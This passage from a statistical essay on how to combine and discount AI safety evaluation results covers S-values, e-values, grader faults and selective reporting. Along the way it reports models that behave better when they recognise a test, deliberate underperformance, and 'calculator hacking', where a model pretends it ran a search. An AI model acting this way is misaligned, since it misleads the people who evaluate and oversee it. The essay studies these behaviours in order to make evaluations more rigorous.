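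In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can convert the 43% into a value of ε. A model may change a choice without concealing anything dangerous, and if it behaves worse in tests than outside them, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, clean results are stronger evidence of safety than they appear.

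### Graders and testers that miss the same danger

If a grader never recognises one type of harm, a model that produces only that type is certain to get a clean result. The S-value against the danger hypothesis for that harm should then be 0 bits, whatever the formula gives. Comparing the grader with human labels will expose the fault only if the labelled outputs include that type of harm.

Nayan and colleagues show how such a check can fail. They graded the HarmBench responses twice, once with a keyword program and once with a language model. For requests in their original wording, the measured compliance rates were almost identical, at 17.9% and 18.0%. For requests reworded to claim that the situation was real, the rates were 17.3% with the keyword program and 12.2% with the language model. At least one grader was wrong about the reworded requests, and comparing the rates on the original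 wording would not have revealed the error. The choice of grader also affected the study's findings. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant effect when graded by the language model and one when graded by the keyword program.

Graders can also share an assumption about the model. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on the model's intentions being visible in its written reasoning. If a future model's written reasoning reveals less, every grader that relies on it could fail at once.

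Testers can fail in a similar way when they try to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They may prompt the model badly, give up too early or provide the wrong tools, and the model may deliberately underperform. Studies of evaluation awareness have this problem too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a fixed set of five questions, which earlier researchers had chosen for one model, understated other models' ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 AUROC.

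Faulty tasks are another cause. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Suppose a test of dangerous coding skills had the same share of broken tasks, and all of them rejected correct answers. Fifty failures in a row would seem to give 7.6 bits against the claim that the model can solve at least 10% of dangerous coding tasks. But a model that can solve 10% of them would pass only 7% of the tasks in the test, so the correct figure is 5.2 bits.

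### Test prompts and real use

A benchmark run with no harmful responses is evidence about the model's harm rate on prompts from the benchmark's source. Suppose 1% of users' prompts are of a kind that this source never produces, such as requests in a language the benchmark leaves out. A model that is harmless on every prompt the source can produce, but harmful on all of the missing kind, would have a harm rate of 1% in use. It would be certain to pass, so even an unlimited number of harmless responses on the benchmark would give 0 bits against a harm rate of 1% or more in use. If users' prompts and the benchmark's prompts have no kind in common, the harm rate in use could be anything from 0 to 100%.

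To get a limit, the developer needs an assumption that links the sources. For example, the developer might assume that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the benchmark, and that the model responds to each kind in the same way in both. Each kind then contributes at most c times as much harm in use, so

harm rate in use ≤ c × harm rate on the benchmark.

A rate of θ or more in use would require a rate of at least θ/c on the benchmark, and N clean prompts give

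S = −N × log2(1 − θ/c)

against it. With c = 10, the 520 clean AdvBench prompts give 0.75 bits against a rate of 1% or more in use, instead of 7.5, and as c grows the figure approaches zero.

Reynolds argues that this kind of link needs evidence of its own. A sound benchmark result and a sound study of real use don't support a combined claim unless the benchmark result establishes what the study assumes. Reynolds's example is legal research software that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built it. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

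Williams and colleagues tried to bring c close to 1. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response and had the new model write a replacement. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

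An S-value from that simulation could have been badly misleading. If a developer had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 and found two cases in 100,000 simulated responses, the result would have given 8.5 bits against a rate at or above the limit, even though the true rate was more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the production system rather than to the prompts. They estimate that without those differences no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

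New uses also expose models to situations that old conversations don't contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

### Faults that are partial or differ between tests

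The cap of log2(1/ε) assumes a fault that hides everything. If a shared fault hides only some harmful outputs, further prompts still help, but slowly. Suppose ε is 5% and the fault hides 90% of harmful outputs, so a harm rate of 1% looks like 0.1%. The chance of a clean record is then

p = 0.05 × 0.999^N + 0.95 × 0.99^N.

This gives 4.8 bits for 520 clean prompts and 11.8 bits for 5,200. The 5,200 prompts would give 4.3 bits with a complete fault and 75.4 bits with no fault.

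Fable 5.2's behaviour on the honeypot would be a partial fault if the model cheated 34% of the time in use but 7% of the time in tests. Thirty clean test runs would seem to give 18 bits of evidence against a cheating rate of 34% or more in use. But at the 7% test rate, the model would have an 11% chance of producing 30 clean runs, so they would give only 3.1 bits.

The cap also rises when evaluations have different weaknesses. Suppose one evaluation has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model completely, and a second evaluation misses 30% of the dangerous models that the first misses. Both miss a dangerous model 1.5% of the time, which raises the cap from 4.3 to 6.1 bits. If the second evaluation also had a 5% chance of a miss, independent of the first, the cap would be 8.6 bits.

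Software engineers once hoped for this kind of independence. They proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that the programs vote, so that one team's mistake would rarely decide the outcome. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the idea with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, six programs never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently.

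Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to go wrong on the hard ones. Let d be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability d². Averaged over all inputs,

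chance that both fail = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is positive unless every input is equally hard. The programs can fail together even if the teams don't communicate or make the same mistake.

For safety evaluations, dangerous models correspond to the inputs and evaluations to the programs. Every row of the table describes two separately designed evaluations that each miss 5% of dangerous models on average.

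| Chance that an evaluation misses a dangerous model | Chance that both miss | Cap on the combined bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every model | 0.25% | 8.6 |
| 41% for one model in ten, 1% for the rest | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| 100% for one model in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% | 4.3 |

The last row shows the shared fault again. If a few dangerous models can pass any evaluation of the usual kind, having a second team write another evaluation of that kind doesn't help.

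In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Programs written by such teams can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided that the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A developer should therefore choose a second evaluation that avoids the first one's weakness. Simulated deployment is a good complement to a benchmark that the model can recognise, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. But if both evaluations use the same bad grader, the developer also needs a different way of judging the outputs, such as experts who look for the types of harm that the automated grader might miss.

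## Combination rules that do not need independence

Fisher's method gives 7.0 bits for two independent results of 5 bits each. Brown's correction adjusts the method for dependence, but it needs covariances that a developer usually can't estimate. Several other rules give a valid combined S-value however the results are related, as long as each p-value is valid on its own. These rules can't correct for a false assumption that all the evaluations share, because the individual p-values are then already wrong.

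### Rules that hold under any dependence

For K results, the Bonferroni correction gives

S = largest S-value − log2(K).

Two results of 5 bits therefore combine to 4.0 bits, which is less than either result alone. The combination loses one bit because it allows the developer to pick the better result after seeing both. A developer who chose one evaluation in advance and ignored the other would keep all 5 bits.

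The correction is most conservative when the tests overlap. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, notes that ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at 0.5% keeps that chance at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other. But positively correlated tests tend to raise false alarms together, so the overall chance of one is smaller than the correction allows for. If the ten tests are copies of one result, the correction subtracts 3.3 bits even though none is needed.

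Other rules use an average instead of the smallest p-value. The plain average of several p-values isn't a valid p-value, but twice the average is:

S = −log2(average p-value) − 1.

To see why the factor of 2 is necessary, suppose that whenever the first of two p-values is below 1/16, the second equals 1/16 minus the first, and that otherwise the two are equal. Each p-value is still uniformly distributed. But their average is 1/32 with probability 1/16, so an average of 1/32 provides only 4 bits of evidence rather than 5.

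Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, extend this result to other kinds of average. Their rule for the geometric mean, which they credit to Mattner, is to multiply it by e. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so

S = average S-value − 1.44 bits.

A developer who doesn't know how the results depend on each other can therefore average the S-values and subtract 1.44 bits, but can't add the S-values. For two results, subtracting 1 bit is enough.

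Hommel's 1983 method is a compromise. It multiplies the smallest p-value by K, the second smallest by K/2, the third by K/3 and so on. It then multiplies the lowest of these products by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Two results of 5 bits each combine to give 4.4 bits.

The table applies these rules to the ten harm categories from the earlier comparison of Fisher's method with Bonferroni.

| Rule | One of 10 bits, nine of 1 bit | One of 10 bits, nine of 0 bits | Ten of 4.3 bits |
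|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Hommel | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Average S-value minus 1.44 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Twice the average p-value | 0.15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Fisher, if independent | 2.7 | 0.25 | 17.1 |

Bonferroni is best at finding one bad category, and the averages are better when every category looks slightly bad. In the last column, none of the rules that allow for every kind of dependence gets near Fisher's 17.1 bits, because they have to account for the possibility that the ten results are little more than copies of one.

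### The harmonic mean and Cauchy methods

Two newer methods try to lose less. The harmonic mean of K p-values is K divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so the smallest p-values dominate it. In bits, before any correction, it is

log2(average of 2^S),

where S stands for each S-value in turn. For one result of 10 bits and nine of 1 bit, this gives 6.7 bits.

Daniel Wilson proposed using the harmonic mean in this way in 2019, and other statisticians soon disputed how far it controls false alarms. It is slightly too generous even for independent tests. With ten of them, the threshold for the harmonic mean must be about 0.040 instead of 0.05 to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. Vovk and Wang show that for K results, where K is more than two, multiplying the harmonic mean by e × ln(K) is enough to control false alarms however the results depend on each other. For ten results this takes off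 2.6 bits, and their exact factor takes off 2.2. The exact factor reduces the 6.7 bits to 4.5, which is fewer than Bonferroni gives.

The Cauchy method of Liu and Xie converts each p-value to a point on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, averages the points and converts back:

p = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(average of tan(π(pᵢ − 1/2))).

The average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one, so the Cauchy method is exact for independent tests. It is also exact for perfect copies, because the average of identical numbers is that number. Two results of 5 bits combine to 5 bits in both cases. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that only the Cauchy method and Simes's method (Hommel's without the last factor), among two broad classes of methods,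 have the same threshold for independent tests as for perfect copies.

A method that is exact at both extremes can still be invalid in between. Simulations in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) suggest that the Cauchy and uncorrected harmonic mean methods raise too many false alarms for some positively correlated normal statistics. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) constructs another case in which the Cauchy method fails. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) also warns of noticeably inflated false alarm rates, but adds that methods with a full guarantee may have little power in practice.

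The Cauchy method's combined p-value is never below the smallest of the separate ones, so by the Bonferroni argument the method can overstate the evidence from K results by at most log2(K) bits. That is 1 bit for two results and 3.3 for ten. Chen and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions on the dependence, the error disappears as the significance level approaches zero, so the method is more trustworthy for large S-values than for borderline ones.

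The Cauchy method is a poor choice for testing the safety hypothesis, though. A benchmark with no harmful outputs has a p-value of 1, which corresponds to plus infinity on the Cauchy scale, so one such benchmark reduces the combined S-value to 0 bits. Stouffer's method has the same problem.

### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative statistic that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a bet against that hypothesis. A statistician pays $1 for a ticket that will pay E dollars, where E is the e-value computed from data not yet seen. If the hypothesis is true, the ticket pays at most $1 on average, so a large payoff is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

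Suppose a $1 ticket has an expected payoff of at most $1 if the hypothesis is true. The chance that it pays $32 or more is then at most 1/32, because a higher chance would push the expected payoff above $1. The same argument applies to any payoff E, so 1/E is a valid p-value and log2(E) is a valid S-value, though usually a conservative one. A $32 payoff is therefore at least 5 bits of evidence against the hypothesis.

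Suppose the statistician puts the whole payoff from one bet into a second bet on independent data. The final payoff is E₁ × E₂, and its expected value is the product of the two expected values, which is still at most 1. The product is therefore an e-value, and

log2(E₁ × E₂) = log2(E₁) + log2(E₂).

The bits from successive bets add exactly, and their total is a valid S-value. The second bet may depend on the first result, as long as it is fair given everything already known. The running payoff is an e-process, a sequence that remains a valid e-value whenever the statistician decides to stop.

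Multiplying the payoffs of two bets is a mistake when the second bet isn't fair given the first result. Suppose a developer reruns a benchmark on which a model had no harmful outputs, and the model always chooses the most probable next token. The rerun will also be clean, so a $1 ticket that pays $13.70 for a clean run is no longer a fair bet. Multiplying the two payoffs would count the same evidence twice.

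When the dependence is unknown, the developer can average the e-values instead, which is like splitting the $1 between several tickets. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the payoffs are related. For the rerun, the average is still $13.70, or 3.8 bits. An average of K e-values is never below the largest divided by K, so it always gives at least as many bits as applying Bonferroni to them. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) reports that averaging is efficient for e-values but invalid for p-values, while Bonferroni is efficient for p-values but not for e-values.

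The harmonic mean method resembles this rule because it averages the values of 1/p. But 1/p has an infinite expected value under a true hypothesis, so it isn't an e-value and the harmonic mean needs a correction.

*The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) points out that averaging e-values across several hypotheses tests whether all of them hold. Averaging the e-values for several danger hypotheses could therefore show only that the model is safe in at least one category. To support the claim that it is safe in every category, the developer still has to use the smallest e-value.

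### Adding two clean benchmarks

A likelihood ratio between two single hypotheses is an e-value for the one in the denominator. To bet against a harm rate of 1% or more, a developer can choose 0.5% as the rival. Each harmless output then multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.99, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or one half. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1.

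At any higher rate of harmful outputs, the expected multiplier is below 1. The ratio is therefore an e-value against the whole danger hypothesis, even though it uses only two rates.

A clean benchmark of 520 prompts turns $1 into $13.70, which is 3.8 bits. A second, independent benchmark of 300 clean prompts adds 2.2 bits, for a total of 6.0, the same as one clean run of 820 prompts. Each harmful output would subtract exactly one bit. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) traces this way of adding evidence to I. J. Good, who called the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence".

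The ordinary S-values for the two benchmarks also add exactly, to 11.9 bits, but only because both results are clean. The e-value bits would add regardless of the results.

### The S-value as an e-value

A developer who has only p-values can convert them to e-values by taking −ln(p), which is the S-value in nats. Greenland and Rafi observe that this is an e-value because it averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true.

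S-values can't simply be added. In betting terms, two S-values in nats are the payoffs from two $1 tickets, so their sum is the return on $2. The developer has to divide the sum by 2 to get the return on $1. If the evaluations are independent, multiplying the S-values is also valid.

The conversion loses most of the evidence. A result of 5 bits is 3.47 nats, so a $1 bet becomes $3.47, which is only log2(3.47) = 1.8 bits. Results of 10 and 20 bits become 2.8 and 3.8 bits. Rognon-Vael and Rossell describe better converters, such as 1/√p − 1, which converts 5, 10 and 20 bits to 2.2, 5.0 and 10.0 bits.

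The table compares the rules on two results of 5 bits. Every row requires each p-value to be valid on its own.

| Rule | Combined S-value | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 7.0 bits | Independent results, from a number of evaluations that doesn't depend on them |
| Cauchy | 5.0 | Independent or identical results; otherwise up to 1 bit too high |
| Hommel | 4.4 | A fixed set of evaluations, with any dependence |
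| Bonferroni, or twice the average p-value | 4.0 | A fixed set of evaluations, with any dependence |
| Product of the S-values in nats | 3.6 | Each p-value is valid given the earlier results, which may decide whether to continue |
| Average of the S-values in nats | 1.8 | A fixed set of evaluations, with any dependence |

With two 5-bit results, the product gives fewer bits than Bonferroni, even though it makes a stronger assumption about dependence, because each result first shrinks to 1.8 bits. With ten independent 5-bit results, the product gives 17.9 bits, Fisher's method gives 22.0, and Bonferroni gives 1.7.

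### Running another evaluation because of the last one

Fisher's method can fail even when all the evaluations are independent, because it requires the developer to fix the number of evaluations without looking at the results. A developer may instead run a second benchmark because the first was promising but inconclusive.

Suppose a developer runs evaluations one at a time, combines all the p-values so far with Fisher's method after each one, and stops once the combined p-value is 0.05 or lower. If every tested hypothesis is true and the developer runs at most two evaluations, the chance of a false alarm is 7.6% instead of 5%. With at most five, it is 11.9%.

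Chugg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a clinical trial. Researchers test a treatment on 50 patients and get a p-value of 0.1, when they had hoped for 0.05. Their boss is encouraged and pays for another 30 patients. The researchers can't combine the two p-values with Fisher's method or calculate an ordinary p-value from all 80 patients, because they would never have run the second batch if the first result had been different.

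In a second version of the story, the boss hears only that the result is "promising but not conclusive" and orders the extra patients, then cancels them after learning that the p-value is 0.1. The data and sample size are exactly as planned, but if the p-value was originally exact, it is still invalid because the trial would have continued if the first batch had turned out differently.

According to Chugg and colleagues, the only known way to keep using p-values here is to convert each one to an e-value and multiply. Suppose the second batch gives a p-value of 0.01. The S-values in nats are 2.30 and 4.61, and their product is 10.6, or 3.4 bits. Fisher's method would give 7.0 bits. The researchers lose about half the apparent evidence, and they would do better to design an e-value for each batch from the start.

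With e-values, a developer can decide to continue testing after seeing the results. For example, a developer who finds 3.8 bits after 520 clean prompts can run 300 more, and the total of 6.0 bits is as valid as if the developer had planned both benchmarks. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to reduce the grading needed in a language-model evaluation. It selects informative samples and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough.

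### Leaving results out

Rognon-Vael and Rossell define selective reporting as considering many analyses, publishing those with the largest or most significant effects, and not saying what else was tried. If a developer runs five independent evaluations of true hypotheses and reports only the two largest S-values, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.05 or less about 21% of the time.

E-values don't correct for selective reporting. A gambler who buys five tickets and shows only the two that paid best will look successful even when every bet was fair. The guarantee applies to the product or average of all five payoffs, and an unreported ticket might have paid nothing, which would make the product zero.

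Readers can still get a valid figure, but only if the developer discloses that there were five evaluations. They can then count the three missing e-values as zero and divide the sum of the two reported ones by five. If both reported e-values are 32, the result is 64/5 = 12.8, or 3.7 bits, whereas multiplying them would give 10 bits.

Choosing the best moment within a single series is less harmful. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 32 is at most 1/32, however long the series runs (Ville's inequality). A developer can therefore report the peak of one running bet as a valid S-value of log2(peak), but can't do the same with the best of several separate bets.

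### Experiments with adaptive audits

In the adaptive audits of Zhou and colleagues, the auditor bets against the hypothesis that every sizeable subgroup of inputs meets a target accuracy, and reports a failure when an initial $1 stake grows to $20, or 4.3 bits of evidence. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however the auditor picks the cases and whenever the audit stops.

Their simplest version bets on one fixed accuracy below the target. Suppose the target is 85% and the auditor bets on 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, a gain of 1.4 bits, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, a loss of 0.5 bits. If the true accuracy in the chosen subgroup is 60%, the average gain is 0.26 bits per question. Polson and colleagues show that the expected number of questions needed to reach a threshold is roughly the threshold in bits divided by this average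 gain, or about 16 questions here.

In the science-question experiment, the researchers ran each method in 100 simulated audits per setting, with up to 250 questions per audit. The chemistry accuracy of the systems with a weakness ranged from 25–40% in the worst setting to 60–77% in the mildest. An auditor who knew about the weakness needed a minimum of 15 to 25 questions, which fits the calculation above. Auditors who had to find the weakness themselves needed more.

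The most powerful method for those auditors made two changes to the simple bet. It used earlier answers to keep re-estimating the accuracy to bet on, and it spread the stake over bets that began at different times, so that it didn't lose all the money on early questions while still learning where the weakness lay. Both changes preserve validity, because each bet uses only past data and a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process.

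When the simulated system had no weakness, no method falsely reported one. With zero false alarms in 100 audits, the 95% upper bound on each method's false alarm rate is about 3%, within the promised 5%. Chemistry accuracy in that setting was 92% to 96%, so a system with every subgroup exactly at the 85% target would have been a harder test. The better auditors needed more questions before they could pass a good system, because their search kept finding its weakest answers.

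The clinical-notes experiment had 2,268 human-checked answers in 28 categories, 11 of which fell below the target accuracy. In 40 audits of up to 400 answers each, the same method was again the most powerful of those not given the weak categories in advance. It tended to sample less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

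These experiments show that small, flexible audits can reach valid conclusions about a failure the auditor finds. All the auditors were automated, and Zhou and colleagues leave audits by people working with AI systems to future research.

### What e-values cost

E-values are more flexible than a test fixed in advance, but they have less power. To reach 4.3 bits against a harm rate of 1% or more, the fixed test needs 299 clean prompts. An e-value based on the likelihood ratio needs 332 if the alternative harm rate is 0.1%, and 595 if it is 0.5%.

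P-values converted to e-values can be even more conservative. In Rognon-Vael and Rossell's simulations of logistic regression, tests using them at the 5% level gave false positives in at most 0.6% of 1,000 datasets, and two other types of e-value gave none. Tests this conservative will also miss real effects. For limiting false discoveries among many hypotheses, e-values did about as well as a standard p-value method that also allows for any dependence. Rognon-Vael and Rossell conclude that the main reason to use e-values is to combine evidence across hypotheses or datasets.

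The other drawback is that the result depends on which alternative hypothesis the analyst chose. The table shows the evidence from 820 prompts against a harm rate of 1% or more.

| Method | No harmful outputs | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-value, rival rate 0.5% | 6.0 bits | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| E-value, rival rate 0.1% | 10.7 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| E-value, rival rate 0% | 11.9 | stake lost | stake lost |
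| Half the stake on 0.5%, half on 0.1% | 9.8 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| S-value, sample size fixed in advance | 11.9 | 8.7 | 4.8 |

Betting on a rate of zero matches the S-value if every output is harmless, but a single harmful output loses the whole stake, and no later result can win it back. Betting on a rate of 0.5% is safer but pays less if every output is harmless. Splitting the stake equally between the two bets yields at most one bit less than the better bet alone.

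The developer has to choose the rival before seeing the outputs, because picking the best row afterwards would be selective reporting again. Chugg and colleagues accept that two analysts can get different e-values from the same data, but reply that p-values depend on the choice of test and Bayes factors on the prior. They concede that statisticians agree less about what makes a good e-value than about what makes a good p-value. A ticket that always pays $1 is also a valid e-value, but it never provides any evidence.

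## One set of evaluation results worked through

The methods for combining evaluations need inputs that usually only the developer has, such as the number of prompts in each benchmark and how many prompts two benchmarks share. An outsider can apply these methods only as far as the developer discloses those inputs.

### What developers disclose

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one harm rate in them came with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None described how the outcomes depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

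The exception is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, with 4 flagged prompts out of 328. These counts give 1.3 bits against a rate of 1% or less and 0.4 bits against a rate of 1% or more, so they hardly help to decide whether the model meets a 1% limit. But they give 5.0 bits against a rate of 3% or more.

All three figures are per prompt, although Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one response was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur points out that one flagged prompt disrupted about half of the model's responses, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are correlated.

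Newer documents give more counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a test of election integrity with 300 harmful prompts. The model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them through the API, the interface for software developers, and to all of them on the claude.ai website. If each prompt ran once, that is one failure through the API and none on the website. Against a harm rate of 1% or more, these results give 2.3 and 4.3 bits respectively.

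The card's margins of error make the results look more certain than they are. For one failure in 300, the exact 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.01% to 1.84%. The card reports this result as 99.67% ± 0.66 percentage points, which implies a harm rate between −0.33%, which is impossible, and 0.99%, just within a 1% limit. The card gives no margin for the 100% result, although a model with a harm rate of 1% would have a 4.9% chance of achieving it.

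Anthropic reports percentages with margins of error rather than counts for its main test of harmful requests. The rate of harmless responses was 94.67% (±0.73) through the API and 99.53% (±0.08) on claude.ai. If these are ordinary 95% margins, the API result is as precise as one from about 3,600 independent prompts, and the claude.ai result as one from about 28,000. These figures don't show whether the claude.ai test used more prompts or the API outcomes were more strongly correlated.

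For another test, the card gives the number of prompts and repeats but not how the failures were distributed across prompts. The model, working as a coding agent, received 61 malicious requests ten times each and refused 90.3% of the time. The roughly 59 failures could have come from six requests that failed almost every time, or from 59 requests that each failed once. If the 610 runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points. If each request always had the same outcome, it would be about 7.4 points.

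In a model report from October, Anthropic (2026) states that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests, both through the API and on claude.ai. Each run gives 4.3 bits of evidence against a harm rate of 1% or more in the configuration it tested. The two results can't be added to get 8.7 bits, because both runs used the same requests and they tested different configurations, since the website adds standing instructions.

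### Preregistered tests in bits

Williams and colleagues simulated the deployment of GPT-5.4 to forecast how often it would misbehave. They preregistered their tests, filing the hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, and published enough detail for readers to convert the tests into bits.

Two of the tests compared the accuracy of the forecasts with that of simpler methods. One method was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other was to extrapolate from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

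The researchers measured how much better or worse the simulation did in each category of misbehaviour, then reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination. The p-value was the fraction of combinations whose average favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average. The comparison with challenging prompts used nine categories, which allow 512 combinations, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/512 and the S-value could not exceed 9 bits.

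The table shows the bits against the hypothesis that the simulation is no better than the simpler method.

| Version of the analysis | Compared with assuming no change | Compared with challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before the model's release | 0.6 bits | 2.9 |
| April 20, after improvements to the simulation | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Final, after correcting two errors | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Williams and colleagues filed the April version after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found a programming error in the estimates from challenging prompts and realized they had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors made the simulation look better than it was. They say the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The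 April figure overstated the strength of the evidence by 3 bits.

The remaining hypothesis was that no new type of misaligned behaviour occurred in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. The test was a search for new types in about 700,000 samples of real traffic from the second and third weeks after the model's release. Because it relied on traffic from after the release, a developer couldn't have used it to decide whether to release the model.

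The researchers set the threshold at 0.00286%. A behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 samples, and the chance that it would appear fewer than ten times is 0.005, or 7.6 bits. They allowed for up to ten new types, so the chance that at least one of them would appear fewer than ten times was at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, or 4.3 bits. The search found no new types, as they had predicted.

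Dividing the 5% among ten types is more cautious than this conclusion requires. The hypothesis is that at least one new type is at or above the threshold. If so, the search finds no new types only when it misses that one, and the probability of missing it is at most 0.005, however many other types there are. The same reasoning supports the minimum rule for several harms. Finding no new types therefore gives 7.6 bits against the hypothesis, given the other assumptions. A threshold of 0.0022% would have given 4.3 bits.

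The most doubtful assumption is that the search has perfect recall, meaning it finds every new type that appears at least ten times in the sample. If it had a 5% chance of missing such a type, the result would fall from 7.6 bits to 4.2, and with a 20% chance it would fall to 2.3.

The evidence for good recall comes from "calculator hacking", the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from these models. They showed that their audit would have found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, but they describe this as limited evidence from one relatively common behaviour. One success in one attempt gives only 1 bit of evidence against the hypothesis that recall is 50% or less.

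The conclusion also covers only the traffic the researchers sampled, which excluded business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. The evaluation also can't rule out much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A million simulated conversations without it would provide 0.14 bits of evidence against a rate that high.

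### An invented example

The following evaluation results are invented. A developer runs three benchmarks on one model and finds no harmful outputs.

| Benchmark | Harm | Clean prompts | Limit on the harm rate | S-value against a rate at or above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | 520 | 1% | 7.5 bits |
| B | Fraud | 300, including 100 that are also in A | 1% | 4.3 |
| C | Weapons | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4 |

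Each S-value is the number of prompts multiplied by −log2(1 − limit). The developer adds the S-values and reports a total of 13.3 bits of evidence that the model is safe.

If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, each of the 100 repeated prompts should count only once. That leaves 720 distinct fraud prompts, each worth 0.0145 bits, for a total of 10.4 bits. If the developer sampled new responses for benchmark B, the correct figure could be as high as 11.9 bits.

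The fraud and weapons S-values now add up to 11.9 bits, but by the minimum rule the evidence for "safe on both" is only the smaller of the two, 1.4 bits. A model exactly at the weapons limit would have a 37% chance of passing benchmark C without a harmful output, whatever it did on the fraud prompts.

So far, the calculation assumes that the evaluations work. Suppose that if the model is dangerous, there is a 5% chance of a shared fault that hides every harmful output, such as a grader that can't recognise them. The p-values become

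fraud: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99^720 = 0.051, or 4.3 bits

weapons: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.999^1,000 = 0.399, or 1.3 bits.

| Calculation | Fraud | Weapons | "Safe on both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 11.9 bits | 1.4 | 13.3 (invalid) |
| Repeated prompts removed, minimum taken | 10.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| With a 5% chance of a shared fault | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The shared fault removes more than half of the fraud evidence but hardly affects the weapons evidence, which was already weak because 1,000 prompts are too few for such a low limit.

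A developer who wants to update the odds of danger needs a likelihood ratio, which is even more sensitive to the fault. Without a fault, the 720 clean fraud prompts favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by 5.2 bits. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that hides harmful outputs at either rate, the chance of a clean record is 7.6% at the lower rate and 5.1% at the higher one, so the evidence for the lower rate falls to 0.6 bits.

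If the fault affects only dangerous models, perhaps because they behave well when they recognise a test, the clean record favours the 1% rate over the 0.5% rate by 0.9 bits. A model with a 0.5% rate and no fault would produce about 3.6 harmful outputs in 720 prompts on average, so a clean record is more likely to come from a dangerous model with a 5% chance of hiding all its harmful outputs.

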